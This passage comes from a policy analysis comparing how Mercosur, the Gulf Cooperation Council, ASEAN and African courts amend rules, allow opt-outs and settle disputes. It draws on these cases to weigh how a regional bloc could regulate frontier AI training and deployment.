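As the table shows, MARPOL's procedure can be slower than a typical Mercosur incorporation. But a government that does nothing under MARPOL is treated as accepting the amendment, whereas in Mercosur its inaction blocks the rule. Treating silence as acceptance would deal with ministries that forget to act and with most empty promises, though a determined opponent could still object. For AI, a bloc would want to combine this approach with a period closer to the 90 days of CITES. It would also need a body able to decide between summits,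 since the CITES conference meets only every two or three years.

Not every rule can be changed through an annex. The Montreal Protocol's parties can adjust the timetable for a chemical already on the list, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that states must ratify. Similarly, a bloc could use an annex to lower a compute threshold or add a dangerous capability to the list of required tests, but a new power to take models off the market would probably need a treaty. Even when an annex can be changed, if a member's statute contains the number 10²⁶, the change binds the state internationally but leaves the statute as it was. The statute should therefore refer to the threshold in the annex "as amended", though some constitutions may not allow this because parliament would be accepting future rules it has not seen.

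Mercosur has already designed something similar. A 2004 decision provided that rules not needing parliamentary approval would take effect on a stated date once each state had published them in its official gazette, and would override conflicting national rules of equal or lower rank. This could have covered the great majority of the bloc's rules, including something like an updated threshold. But each member first had to set up a national procedure for it. The decision required members to have completed or started this by 5 October 2004, and they were still negotiating how to do it when Ventura's paper was written.

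Easier updating also makes the rules easier to weaken. A technical committee that can lower a threshold in 90 days can usually raise it just as quickly, perhaps after a developer has promised to build a data centre, and few voters follow its meetings. A bloc could reduce this risk by requiring a larger majority to loosen the annex than to tighten it.

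## Opt-outs, exceptions and members that stay outside

A state can leave a bloc's rule out of its national law without breaking a promise. Kuwait and Qatar still have no value-added tax, ten years after signing a Gulf agreement to introduce one, but the agreement sets them no deadline. Indonesia had no obligations under ASEAN's 2002 agreement on smoke from forest fires until it ratified the agreement more than a decade later. People often call both of these cases opt-outs, and they use the same word for at least three other arrangements that work differently.

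| Form | What the state does | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated opt-out | Stays outside with the other members' consent | "ASEAN minus X", in the ASEAN Charter | Willing members can start first, if all agree to let them |
| Delayed start | Accepts the rule but applies it later | GCC agreement on VAT, 2016 | Four of six members apply it, at three different rates |
| List of exceptions | Applies the rule but leaves out certain items | Mercosur's common external tariff | Each founding member may exempt between 150 and 699 product codes |
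| Refusal to ratify | Signs a treaty but does not consent to be bound | ASEAN haze agreement, 2002 | The main source of the smoke stayed outside until 2014 |
| Withdrawal | Leaves a project it had joined | Gulf monetary union | Two of six members left, and the other four have no common currency |

Other members can hold a state to a commitment it has accepted but not yet carried out. They can't demand the same of a state that never ratified the commitment, or of one they excused through a negotiated opt-out.

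### The Gulf's value-added tax

All six GCC members signed the VAT agreement on 27 November 2016. The text published by ZATCA, the Saudi tax authority, set a standard rate of 5% and came into force once two states had deposited their ratifications. Each state then had to pass its own VAT law. Under Article 78, a state stays outside the agreement until its law takes effect.

| Member | VAT began | Standard rate |
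|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | January 2018 | 15% since July 2020 |
| United Arab Emirates | January 2018 | 5% |
| Bahrain | January 2019 | 10% |
| Oman | April 2021 | 5% |
| Qatar | Not yet | None |
| Kuwait | Not yet | None |

Oman started the tax before it ratified the agreement. Its VAT began on 16 April 2021, according to Arab News' *Kuwait may take 4 years to introduce personal taxes*, and the sultan's decree of ratification, published by Decree.om (2021), dates from 7 July. A government that wants a rule can evidently apply it before ratifying the treaty.

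Qatar has still not introduced the VAT it expected to launch in 2018. In March of that year, EY's *Qatar to implement VAT during the second half of 2018* (2018) relayed the government's projection. By February 2026 the cabinet had approved a draft law, but it remained unpublished, according to PwC's *Other taxes* (2026). The International Monetary Fund was still encouraging Qatar to introduce the tax in 2026, Zawya reported.

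Kuwait is further from introducing VAT. Its parliament repeatedly postponed the tax, and in February 2024 the government ruled it out in a four-year plan, according to VATCalc, a tax software company. The emir suspended parliament that May, which removed one obstacle, but Kuwait still did not introduce VAT. It has introduced an excise tax on goods such as tobacco and energy drinks. *New taxes in Kuwait?* (Ata, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Kuwait became the last of the six GCC members to ratify the bloc's excise agreement, which was signed on the same day as the VAT agreement. The tax took effect on 30 November, according to *الضريبة الانتقائية تدخل حيز التنفيذ في الكويت اليوم* (2026), a report in the Kuwaiti daily Al-Anba.

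The members that did introduce VAT soon stopped charging the same rate. The agreement fixed the rate at 5%, but Saudi Arabia tripled its rate during the coronavirus pandemic, and Bahrain later doubled its own. Their neighbours had little recourse, because a dispute could go to arbitration only if the states involved agreed.

The members eventually changed the agreement to fit what they were already doing. An amendment that Saudi Arabia approved in May 2026 makes 5% the minimum VAT rate and lets each state charge more, according to Baker McKenzie's *Middle East GCC VAT framework update* (2026). PwC's *New Amendments to the Gulf Co-operation Council Unified VAT Agreement* (2026) adds that the other members still had to pass their own measures before it could take effect in their countries. When goods cross from a state without VAT into one that has it, the amendment also lets the destination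 state charge VAT at its border if there is no proof that the buyer paid elsewhere.

A shared minimum suits safety rules better than a uniform requirement, since a state that demands more testing than its neighbours does them no harm. But the Gulf's minimum tax rate applies only to states that have the tax, and a shopper or company wanting to avoid paying would choose one of the two that don't.

### Leaving the monetary union

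In December 2001 the GCC's Supreme Council told all members to peg their currencies to the US dollar by January 2003, and set January 2010 as the deadline for a common Gulf currency. Oman announced in 2006 that it would not take part because it found the date too optimistic, according to *The Gulf Monetary Union* (Antoniades, 2011). Kuwait dropped its dollar peg in 2007 but stayed in the project.

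The United Arab Emirates left the GCC monetary union pact in May 2009. Its foreign ministry gave no reason in the statement carried by Emirates 24/7's *UAE pulls out of GCC monetary union pact*. MEED's *Local rivalries threaten Gulf integration* attributes the exit to a decision to put the Monetary Council, the likely forerunner of a central bank, in Riyadh instead of Abu Dhabi. Antoniades also thinks the timing was not a coincidence. Saudi Arabia then produced 46% of the bloc's output and had 67% of its people, and smaller members feared that it would set the common monetary policy.

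Oman and the United Arab Emirates left the planned Gulf monetary union before its treaty was signed. The remaining four members (Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia) signed in June 2009 and had all ratified by February 2010. Their treaty, the Gulf Monetary Council's *GCC Monetary Union Agreement*, is surprisingly supranational. It provides for a central bank that takes no instructions from governments, sets one monetary policy for all members and can fine national central banks that breach their obligations. Four Gulf states have accepted, at least on paper, the kind of narrow common authority that frontier AI rules would need.

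The bank does not exist. Under the treaty, the Supreme Council must pass a resolution to create it, and Oman and the UAE, which also sit on that council, could each block it. Oman said it would not obstruct the others even though the matter required unanimity, according to domain-b's *Four Gulf states sign pact on monetary union*. The treaty also lets the Monetary Council choose the date for the currency, but it has not set one. The Gulf Monetary Council's *About GMCO* page still lists four members and a single currency as an aim.

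The two withdrawals only partly explain why the Gulf states still have no common currency. They took away the bloc's second-largest economy, and with it much of the reason for a common currency. But Antoniades also points to the global financial crisis and to slow progress on the economic conditions for joining, and the four remaining members have had more than sixteen years to go ahead without the others. Their treaty allows Oman and the UAE to join later if they meet those conditions and the Supreme Council approves.

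### Mercosur's lists of exceptions

Mercosur has had a common external tariff since the mid-1990s. Under it, importers should pay the same duty on a machine from China or Germany whether it lands in Buenos Aires or Santos. Otherwise, they would use the cheapest entry point, and the other members would have to keep checking goods at borders that the customs union was supposed to open.

Each member nevertheless keeps a national list of products on which it may charge more or less than the common rate. In June 2025 Mercosur let every member add up to 50 product codes to its list. Argentina had asked for the change so that members could negotiate with the United States over President Trump's tariffs or retaliate, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Mercosur to expand common tariff exemptions as trade war rages*. Argentina and Brazil may now exempt up to 150 codes each until 2028, Uruguay 275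 until 2029 and Paraguay 699 until 2030 (MercoPress, *Mercosur widens list of external tariff-free goods*, 2025).

The nomenclature has roughly 10,000 codes, so Brazil's list covers about 1.5% of them and Paraguay's about 7%. No more than 30% of the added codes may fall in one economic sector, and a state may not use them to lower the tariff on a product if its Mercosur neighbours are already significant exporters of it.

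*MERCOSUR approves expansion of LETEC by 50 additional codes* (2025), by the law firm Trench Rossi Watanabe, describes the expansion as temporary, but Mercosur members have kept changing their exception lists for three decades without getting rid of them. The decision approving the expansion, which Uruguay's Ministerio de Economía y Finanzas annexed to a decree, cites ten earlier Council decisions, the oldest from 1994.

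A bloc could still sensibly put a ceiling and an end date on exceptions to an AI rule, but a few exceptions would do far more damage in this case. By the CSIS count, only three models were above California's compute threshold in May 2026, so exempting one would have removed a third of the models the rule covered.

### ASEAN minus X

In a negotiated opt-out, the members agree in advance that a state may stay outside. Denmark has the best-known examples. After its voters rejected the EU's Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, the other members agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency and common defence. The voters then accepted the treaty in 1993. Denmark gave up the defence opt-out in 2022 but still has its own currency.

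ASEAN uses a general formula, "ASEAN minus X", instead of exemptions for named countries. The members that are ready carry out a commitment, and the rest (the X) join when they can. Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter allows this only for carrying out economic commitments, and only "where there is a consensus to do so".

All members must therefore agree twice, first to adopt the commitment and then to let some members start without the rest. A government that dislikes a rule can refuse at either point. But once all members have agreed to flexible participation, a member that does nothing delays the rule only for itself, so the formula prevents the veto by inaction seen in Mercosur.

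Under ASEAN's 2009 agreement on air services, the members that had ratified opened routes to one another's airlines. Indonesia, the region's largest market, did not accept the full package until 2016, and then opened only some of its airports. Airlines in the other countries had several years of easier access to each other's markets, but they gained much less than they would have with Indonesia included.

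Article 21 covers only economic commitments, so it may not cover some frontier AI rules. A duty to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks looks more like a security commitment than a trade one, and a reluctant member could argue that Article 21 does not apply. ASEAN could avoid this argument by placing the duty under an economic treaty, such as the digital agreement it signed in November 2026, which already lets members that are ready go first.

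### The haze agreement

For decades, fires in Indonesia have regularly spread smoke across parts of Southeast Asia. Companies and farmers burn forest and drained peatland because it is a cheap way to clear land, mostly to grow oil palm and pulpwood, and peat can smoulder underground for weeks. After the fires of 1997 and 1998, the ASEAN members signed the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution in Kuala Lumpur in June 2002.

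The agreement obliges its parties to prevent and monitor fires, pass the necessary laws, and respond promptly when an affected neighbour asks for information. It contains no penalties. Foreign firefighters can enter only with the consent of the state where the fire is burning, and the parties settle disputes by consultation and negotiation.

The ASEAN haze agreement came into force in November 2003, after six ratifications. Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei, where much of the smoke drifted, were among the first parties. Indonesia, the main source of the smoke, stayed outside for more than a decade. Its parliament rejected the treaty in 2008. Some legislators objected that it dealt with smoke but did nothing about illegal logging, from which neighbouring countries profited.

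Severe haze returned in 2006 and again in June 2013, when Singapore's air pollution index reached a record 401, far above the hazardous threshold of 300. Indonesia's parliament finally approved the treaty in September 2014, and the government deposited the ratification in January 2015.

The worst fires since the 1990s broke out later that year. They burned about 2.6 million hectares and cost Indonesia some $16 billion, by the World Bank's estimate. Researchers at Harvard and Columbia attributed about 100,000 early deaths in the region to the smoke. In 2019, fires burned about 1.6 million hectares, and haze again reached Singapore and Malaysia. In 2023, fires burned about 1.2 million hectares.

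Weather accounts for much of this pattern. The years 1997, 2015 and 2023 all had a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to Indonesia, and the wetter years in between had far fewer fires. If we compare only dry years, the burned area fell by more than half between 2015 and 2023. That is a real improvement, but much of it probably has causes other than the treaty. Indonesia stopped issuing new permits to clear primary forest and peatland in 2011, before it joined the treaty, and it set up an agency to restore peatland in 2016 in response to the previous year's fires. The treaty may have helped a little, but it would be hard to show that it led Indonesia to do anything the 2015 fires would not have forced anyway.

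### When flexibility helps

The argument for letting members stay outside is that the willing can start and the others can join once they see that the rule works. The Gulf's experience with VAT supports this argument fairly well. Two states introduced the tax first, two more followed within a little over three years, and four countries now share a common tax framework. Under Mercosur's formal rule, which requires waiting for the last member, the Gulf would still have no common VAT.

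The argument against letting members opt out is that the member that matters most can stay outside, which a count of members doesn't show. By 2010, nine of ASEAN's ten members were parties to the haze agreement, but the tenth was Indonesia, where most of the fires were.

The two cases differ mainly in who benefits when a state acts alone. A government that introduces VAT collects the revenue even if its neighbours do not introduce it. Preventing fires costs Indonesia money, but part of the benefit goes to people in Singapore and Malaysia. Flexibility therefore works when a state gains enough from joining to justify its own costs, but works badly when joining would mostly protect people in other states.

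Frontier AI rules contain duties of both types. Requiring incident reports gives a state useful information about the models its own hospitals and banks depend on. A state that restricts a dangerous training run protects the whole world but may lose an investment. To see how an absent member would affect each type, suppose five members of a six-member bloc adopt a rule and the sixth, which hosts the region's main data centres, does not.

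### A duty on deployment

Suppose the rule requires a developer to file a safety report and agree to testing before it offers a model to customers in a participating state, and to report serious incidents afterwards.

The developer must still follow the rule if it runs the model in the sixth state and serves the other five over the internet, because the duty depends on where the customers are. Gulf VAT already works this way for digital services. Article 20 of the agreement places an electronically supplied service where the customer actually uses it, so Saudi Arabia can tax a subscription even if the supplier has no computers in the country.

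The VAT agreement also covers suppliers that are hard to reach. If a supplier is not resident in the state where it owes the tax, a business customer registered there for VAT must pay the tax itself. A bloc could similarly forbid its banks, ministries and power companies from using a frontier model unless the developer had filed the required reports. National regulators can enforce a rule against those customers even when they cannot reach the developer.

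A deployment duty can therefore be useful even if the host stays outside, provided that the five markets together are worth enough for the developer to comply. But without the host, the five cannot send inspectors into the data centre, order its operator to preserve logs, or have the machines switched off in an emergency. They depend on the developer for all of this.

They also remain exposed to whatever the developer allows in the sixth state. In the test case, AI agents running on the host's computers broke into systems in a neighbouring country. If the agents' user was a customer in the host state, a duty tied to sales in the injured state would not cover that use. The injured state would benefit only if the developer gave every customer the same safeguards. Many developers probably would, because one version is usually simpler to maintain, but the rule would not require it.

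### A duty on training

Now suppose the duty applies to large training runs inside the bloc. A developer would have to notify the authority before starting, protect the model's weights from theft, test for dangerous capabilities during training, and pause if the tests found a serious problem.

If the sixth state hosts all the large data centres, the rule is much like the haze agreement before Indonesia ratified it in 2014, because five members have accepted duties about something that happens in the sixth. The problem could be worse for AI. Indonesia's ratification brought the source of the smoke under the treaty because peatland can't move, but a developer can build its next data centre in any country that hasn't joined.

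Something like this has already happened in ASEAN, though for reasons unrelated to safety. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, and resumed on limited terms in 2022. Much of the new construction went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which grew from almost no capacity in 2021 into one of the region's largest clusters within about three years. Training should be easier to relocate than most of that work, because the computers do not need to be near users. But a safety duty would give companies much less reason to leave than Singapore's halt on all new capacity did.

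How mild depends on what the duty demands. Take a data centre that uses 500 megawatts of electricity and cost $20 billion, mostly for chips that last about five years. The figures are only illustrative. Suppose that notification, security and testing cost the developer $20 million a year. A difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity would be worth

500,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.01 ≈ $44 million a year,

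more than twice the cost of the duty. A country with slightly cheaper power could impose it and still be the better location.

A pause would be much more expensive. The equipment in this example loses about $4 billion of its value every year, so leaving it idle for 90 days would waste nearly $1 billion. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, but the possibility of such an order could still influence where it builds next. It is much less likely to abandon an existing site, where it has already paid for the buildings and the power connection. A bloc without the host could therefore introduce reporting and security duties with little risk of driving data centres away, but a power to halt training would give developers a strong reason to build in the sixth state.

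Firms can also move from a country outside an agreement to those inside it. Antoniades argued that Bahrain had to join the Gulf monetary union because many financial firms would otherwise leave for member countries. Membership would have meant stricter common rules, but also access to a larger market with one currency. An AI agreement would need to offer a comparable benefit, such as public contracts reserved for models trained in participating states, or a single safety assessment that all of them accept.

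#### Training duties as a condition of sale

The five members could also avoid the problem by applying the duty to models sold on their territory rather than to training runs there. Developers could sell a model there only if they had secured the weights and run the specified tests during training, wherever they trained it. The EU similarly charges importers of steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them abroad, so a factory gains less by moving. Its AI Act also makes developers assess risks that arise from a model's development.

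This version would hold up much better if the host stayed outside, because moving the data centre would no longer remove the duty. But the five would have trouble verifying compliance, since they would be relying on records from a site they could not visit, and a developer that had skipped a test might be able to write a convincing account of it later. Requiring developers to admit independent auditors as a condition of sale would help, unless the host state refused to let the auditors in.

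A condition of sale would also not cover a model that the developer never sells, like the internal research model in the Hugging Face hack. The five could only threaten to keep the company's other products out. Only the state where the data centre is located and the state where the company is based can regulate such a model directly.

The two duties therefore need different participation rules. A bloc could start a deployment duty among whichever members are ready and let the others join later, as the Gulf did with VAT. It would do better to delay any power to halt training until the members with most of the region's computing capacity have ratified. In the Gulf those would mainly be Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and either could then block the power by staying out. The choice of host city for the common authority might be enough to make one of them stay out, as it was in 2009.

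## Courts and sanctions between member states

Members of the four blocs rarely take a neighbour to a court or panel for breaking a common rule it has accepted, even when they can. No ASEAN member is known to have used the bloc's trade dispute system in the thirty years since its creation. Mercosur's tribunal last ruled in 2012, and the GCC's dispute commission has no known cases. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has received far more cases because some states let individuals sue them there, but five governments have since withdrawn that right.

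### How a dispute between states works

Several of these systems follow the procedure the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses to settle trade disputes between its members. A government that thinks another has broken an agreement first asks for talks. If the talks fail, the government asks for a panel of experts, who hear both sides and write a report. The losing government then has a set time to change the offending law. If it does not, the winner may "suspend concessions", which usually means raising tariffs on the loser's goods until the loser complies.

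If a ruling takes effect only when every member approves it, the losing member can veto it. Since 1995 the WTO has used the opposite rule, called negative consensus, under which a panel's report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

| | GCC | ASEAN (economic disputes) | Mercosur | African Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Member states, but the Supreme Council chooses whether to refer the dispute | Member states | Member states; a firm has to persuade its government to act | States, AU bodies, and individuals where the state allows it |
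| Who decides | The Supreme Council, on the advice of a commission formed for the case | A panel, then an appeal body | Arbitrators, then the Permanent Review Tribunal | Judges |
| Can the loser block the ruling? | Probably | No | No | No |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None stated | Suspended trade concessions | Suspended trade concessions | A report to the AU, whose Assembly may impose sanctions |
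| Known use | None | None | Six tribunal rulings since 2005, none after 2012 | Hundreds of applications, nearly all from individuals and NGOs |

The African Union's free trade area has its own dispute system, modelled on the WTO's, but no state is known to have used it.

### ASEAN's unused protocols

ASEAN's written rules are surprisingly strict. Under its 2019 protocol on dispute settlement, a committee of senior economic officials has to set up a panel within 45 days of a request, unless all its members agree not to. It must also adopt the panel's report unless all its members agree not to. A government that doesn't reply counts as agreeing to proceed, so a member cannot delay a case by staying silent.

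ASEAN's 2019 dispute settlement protocol took effect on 20 June 2022, when Indonesia became the tenth member to complete its procedures, according to the treaty record. It covers future economic agreements as well as existing ones. A dispute over the Digital Economy Framework Agreement would therefore go to an ASEAN panel unless that agreement has its own procedure.

ASEAN's earlier protocol, from 2004, was in force for more than seventeen years without a single case. *Dispute Settlement in ASEAN* (Hongvichit, 2025) reports that no member has used the system in any form since 1996.

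ASEAN members have taken some of their disputes to outside courts. *If You Build It They Still Will Not Come* (Ewing-Chow and Yusran, 2014) lists seven such cases between 1959 and 2013. Four went to the International Court of Justice, two to the WTO and one to a tribunal under the law of the sea. Most were about territory, including two over the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodia-Thailand border. A third WTO case, between Vietnam and Indonesia, came later.

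Ewing-Chow and Yusran offer three explanations for why the regional dispute system goes unused. ASEAN governments prefer to manage disputes through private talks, they trust outside courts more when talks fail, and they know that ASEAN's institutions have few staff and little money. Governments that use an ASEAN panel also have to help pay for it, while the WTO pays for its panels from its own budget.

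*ASEAN Further Enhances Its Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (Sim, 2020) puts more blame on procedural flaws and bureaucratic inertia. The 2004 protocol gave a panel only 60 days to report, which lawyers widely considered too short. The 2019 protocol allows six months, or nine in exceptional cases. The longer deadline removed one good reason to avoid the system, but members still haven't used it.

ASEAN members may soon have more reason to use their own dispute system. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to function since the end of 2019, so a losing state can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Foo, in *Reflecting on ASEAN Members' Disputes at the World Trade Organisation*, hoped that this would lead members to try the ASEAN system instead. But when the Philippines put duties on Vietnamese cement in 2019, Vietnam spoke of going to the WTO and then held talks. By late 2021 neither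 country had taken the matter further.

ASEAN has added another informal way to settle disputes. Its *2nd Protocol to Amend ATIGA Appendix Chapter 16* (2025), part of a revision of its trade in goods agreement, provides for mediation separate from that already available under the 2019 protocol.

ASEAN's rules are much weaker for disputes outside economics. Under a 2010 protocol to the ASEAN Charter, arbitration needs the consent of both sides. If one refuses, the foreign ministers can direct them to arbitrate, but the ministers decide by consensus, so the state that refused can block the decision. In 2010, Cambodia asked ASEAN's chair to mediate its dispute with Thailand over the Preah Vihear temple, but Thailand refused. A dispute over a cyberattack by AI agents could easily end the same way if the duty to prevent such attacks were in a security agreement instead of an economic one.

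### Mercosur's tribunal and the tyre dispute

Mercosur has a tribunal with compulsory jurisdiction, so a member cannot refuse to appear. Under the Olivos Protocol, signed in 2002, three arbitrators hear a case first. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Permanent Review Tribunal in Asunción, or the two can agree to go there directly. The tribunal's rulings are final, and it meets only when it has a case.

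Ballhorst and Curvale (2025), in *El sistema de solución de controversia del Mercosur*, count six rulings in twenty years under Mercosur's current dispute settlement system. Four of them concerned a single Argentine ban on tyres from Uruguay. Arbitrators issued ten rulings under the previous system. A complaining member state can choose to take its dispute to the WTO instead.

#### From ruling to retaliation

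In August 2002 Argentina banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new outer layer. Uruguay, which made and exported them, argued that they were no more harmful than new tyres. Argentina defended the ban on environmental grounds.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Uruguay gives notice of arbitration |
| October 2005 | The arbitrators decide for Argentina by a majority |
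| December 2005 | The Permanent Review Tribunal reverses the decision and orders Argentina to change or repeal the law |
| January 2006 | The tribunal rejects Argentina's request for clarification on 31 points |
| April 2007 | Uruguay puts a 16% tariff on Argentine tyres |
| June 2007 | The tribunal rejects Argentina's complaint that the tariff is excessive |
| November 2007 | Argentina's Congress passes a new law that allows some imports |
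| April 2008 | The tribunal finds that the new law still breaks Mercosur rules |

Argentina's new law capped imports of retreaded tyres from each country at the number of used tyres Argentina had already exported there. The tribunal held that this still discriminated against foreign producers, since Argentina put no such limit on its own producers. The tribunal let Uruguay keep the tariff until Argentina complied. The tribunal's summary of the case, *Laudo Nº 01/2008* (Tribunal Permanente de Revisión, 2021), records no later step by Argentina.

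The court issued its final ruling just ten months after Uruguay gave notice, but Argentina was still in breach more than two years after that ruling. Argentina's only concession was partial and came after Uruguay retaliated.

Retaliation is also harder for a small country. In *The Law of MERCOSUR* (2010), edited by Franca Filho, Lixinski and Olmos Giupponi, the lawyer Nadine Susani reports the objection that such measures work only for states with a lot of foreign trade. A Uruguayan tariff raises prices for Uruguayan drivers but may hardly affect Argentina's economy. Brazil or Argentina could do far more damage to Uruguay by retaliating.

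#### Ruling on a government's inaction

A less famous case is closer to what frontier AI rules would need. Argentina complained that Brazil had not put five Mercosur resolutions on pesticides into its national law, and in 2002 the arbitrators ruled that Brazil had to do so. A regional court can therefore order a state to close an implementation gap, though Susani notes that some Argentine producers kept complaining about Brazil's rules.

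The other case concerned the conduct of private citizens. Argentine environmental groups blocked the roads to two bridges into Uruguay to protest against pulp mills on the Uruguayan side of the river. Uruguay argued that Argentina should have kept the roads open. In September 2006 the arbitrators agreed that Argentina had not done enough, but they declined to tell it what to do in future. Two months later protesters blocked one of the bridges again, and it stayed closed until 2010.

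In the AI test case, the injured state would have to argue, much as Uruguay did, that the host state had failed to control someone on its territory. The harm could continue even if the injured state won.

### The Qatar rift and the Gulf's missing commission

The GCC Charter provides for a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes, but the commission has no permanent members. The Supreme Council decides whether to refer a dispute to it, then appoints members for that case. The commission gives the council a recommendation or an opinion, which the council may follow or ignore.

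The bloc's worst crisis began on 5 June 2017, when Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar. They closed their airspace and ports to it, and Saudi Arabia shut Qatar's only land border. Egypt, which is not a GCC member, joined them. The four states accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and made thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Qatar denied the accusation and rejected the demands.

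Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain blockaded Qatar, a fellow member of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), in 2017. The dispute was surely a matter for the GCC's dispute settlement commission, but the Supreme Council is not known to have referred it. It probably could not have done so without the three states' agreement, because substantive decisions need unanimity. Kuwait mediated instead, and the dispute ended at a summit in the Saudi town of Al-Ula in January 2021.

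In the meantime, Qatar took its legal complaints outside the Gulf, to the WTO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency and the International Court of Justice. A WTO panel found in 2020 that Saudi Arabia had failed to protect the broadcasting rights of the Qatari network beIN. The International Court dismissed Qatar's discrimination case against the United Arab Emirates for lack of jurisdiction in February 2021, a month after the reconciliation.

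The Gulf's 2001 economic agreement goes further than the Charter. Citizens can complain to the Secretariat if a member fails to carry it out, and the agreement provides for a judicial commission to decide disputes "when deemed necessary". But these provisions would help people harmed by an AI developer only if AI rules came under the agreement and the members used the commission.

### Courts that individuals could use

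The African Court in Arusha, Tanzania, hears cases about the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and other human rights treaties (RFK Human Rights, *Tunisia's Withdrawal from the African Court of Human and Peoples' Rights*). A state that joins the court accepts cases from other states and from certain AU bodies. Individuals and NGOs can sue that state directly only if it makes a separate declaration under Article 34(6) of the court's protocol. Twelve states had made this declaration by 2025.

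Five of the twelve have changed their minds, according to the African Court Coalition, a network that supports the court.

| State | Year of withdrawal | Cases that came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 2016 | A claim by the jailed opposition politician Victoire Ingabire |
| Tanzania | 2019 | More rulings than against any other state |
| Benin | 2020 | An order to suspend local elections |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2020 | An order to suspend an arrest warrant for the politician Guillaume Soro |
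| Tunisia | 2025 | A 2022 ruling against the president's emergency decrees, and a 2023 case by families of detained opposition figures |

Tunisia's withdrawal took effect in March 2026, a year after its notice, and the government gave no official reason, according to International IDEA's *Tunisia withdraws individuals' and NGOs' access to African Court* (2025). In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2025), a group of Tunisian and international organisations called the withdrawal part of a wider retreat from human rights and the rule of law in the country. The timing of all five withdrawals makes it unlikely that the governments objected mainly to procedure.

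Even the states that stayed have mostly ignored the court. By its own figures from around 2021, states had fully complied with about 7% of its judgments, partly complied with another 18%, and done nothing about the remaining 75%. The AU's Assembly can impose political and economic sanctions on members that disregard its decisions. It has suspended several governments after coups but is not known to have punished one for ignoring the court.

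#### The SADC Tribunal

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a smaller bloc within the African Union, went further and shut down its tribunal. The tribunal opened in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005 and let individuals sue governments. In November 2008 it ruled for Mike Campbell and other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had taken without compensation. It found that Zimbabwe had denied them access to its courts and discriminated against them by race.

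Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal referred the matter to SADC's leaders. In 2010 the leaders suspended the tribunal instead of acting against Zimbabwe, and they later let the judges' terms run out. A protocol signed in 2014 would limit a revived tribunal to disputes between states.

In 2013, however, South Africa's Constitutional Court let the farmers enforce an order for legal costs against property that the Zimbabwean government owned in Cape Town. This sort of remedy worries governments because a national court can apply it without a minister's approval.

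A similar attack on the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS failed. In 2008 the court ruled that the Gambia had unlawfully arrested a journalist and held him in secret. The Gambia tried in 2009 to restrict the court's powers, but the other members refused. The legal scholars Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer compared the two episodes in 2016 and attributed the different outcomes largely to how hard civil society groups and the blocs' own officials fought for the courts. A bloc that wanted a lasting AI tribunal would need people outside government willing to defend it.

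### Venezuela's suspension

The best evidence that an intergovernmental bloc can punish a member comes from Mercosur, which acted without a court. When Venezuela became a member in August 2012, it had four years to put the bloc's existing rules into its own law. When the deadline passed in August 2016, it had still not adopted many of them, including Mercosur's main trade agreement and a protocol on human rights. The four founders gave Venezuela until 1 December to finish, and on 2 December they told it that it could no longer exercise its rights as a member.

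Mercosur took away Venezuela's vote and seat less than four months after Venezuela missed the deadline to adopt the bloc's rules into national law, the kind of failure that creates an implementation gap. This was quick and severe by the standards of these blocs. The founding members could point to a clear obligation and a date that Venezuela had accepted. Uruguay's left-wing government had been reluctant to confront Venezuela, but it went along with the other founders.

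But all four founders had also left many common rules out of their own law, as Arnold's count showed, and none lost any rights for it. New members had a fixed deadline for adopting existing rules, while the founders usually did not. This difference explains why Venezuela was easier to punish, but it is a weaker explanation of why anyone wanted to punish it.

The change of governments explains that. Venezuela had joined when left-wing allies governed Argentina and Brazil. Paraguay, whose senate opposed Venezuela's entry, was suspended at the time for removing its own president. By late 2016 Argentina and Brazil had new governments hostile to Nicolás Maduro's. Venezuela was due to take over Mercosur's rotating presidency in July 2016, which Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay did not want. The Mercosur rules Venezuela had not adopted gave them a legal reason to prevent it. In August 2017 the founders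 suspended Venezuela a second time, for breaking the bloc's commitment to democracy, which was probably closer to their original objection.

Politics therefore explains most, but not all, of the decision to act. If Venezuela had met its deadline, the founders would have lacked that ground for acting in 2016 and would have had to use the democracy clause earlier, when Uruguay might well have objected. Governments that wanted to act could cite the missed deadline, a reason that a reluctant partner could accept.

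In 2012 Paraguay used an emergency procedure to ask Mercosur's tribunal to overturn Paraguay's suspension and Venezuela's admission. The tribunal declined because that procedure covers only urgent disputes over goods, such as food that would spoil at the border. Venezuela announced in 2016 that it would use the Olivos Protocol to challenge its treatment, but no ruling followed.

Suspension would be an awkward way to punish a host state that failed to enforce frontier AI rules. The state would lose its vote, but its data centres would keep running, and the other members would lose whatever influence they had over them. Suspension might work better as a threat, particularly against a new member that wanted access to the bloc's market. The threat would be hard to believe if it were made against a large founding member.

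### Two readings of an empty docket

A court that hears no cases has not necessarily failed. Governments may settle their disputes quietly because they could otherwise end up in court, or because they value good relations. They may also avoid the court because they expect a ruling to change nothing.

ASEAN's record is decent evidence that member states settle disputes quietly. Thailand and the Philippines negotiated privately over cigarette taxes for three years. The public learned of the dispute only because the Philippines took it to the WTO in 2008. Ewing-Chow and Yusran know of other trade disputes that members resolved without any announcement. A researcher who counts only court cases would miss these.

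ASEAN governments could also take similar disputes to the WTO, a court they trusted, but they did so only three times between 1995 and late 2021. One of those cases ended in an agreement within months. Even a well-regarded ASEAN court would therefore have heard very few cases, so the lack of cases is weaker evidence about the quality of ASEAN's protocols than it first seems. Ewing-Chow and Yusran add that governments rarely use the dispute systems of other free trade areas either.

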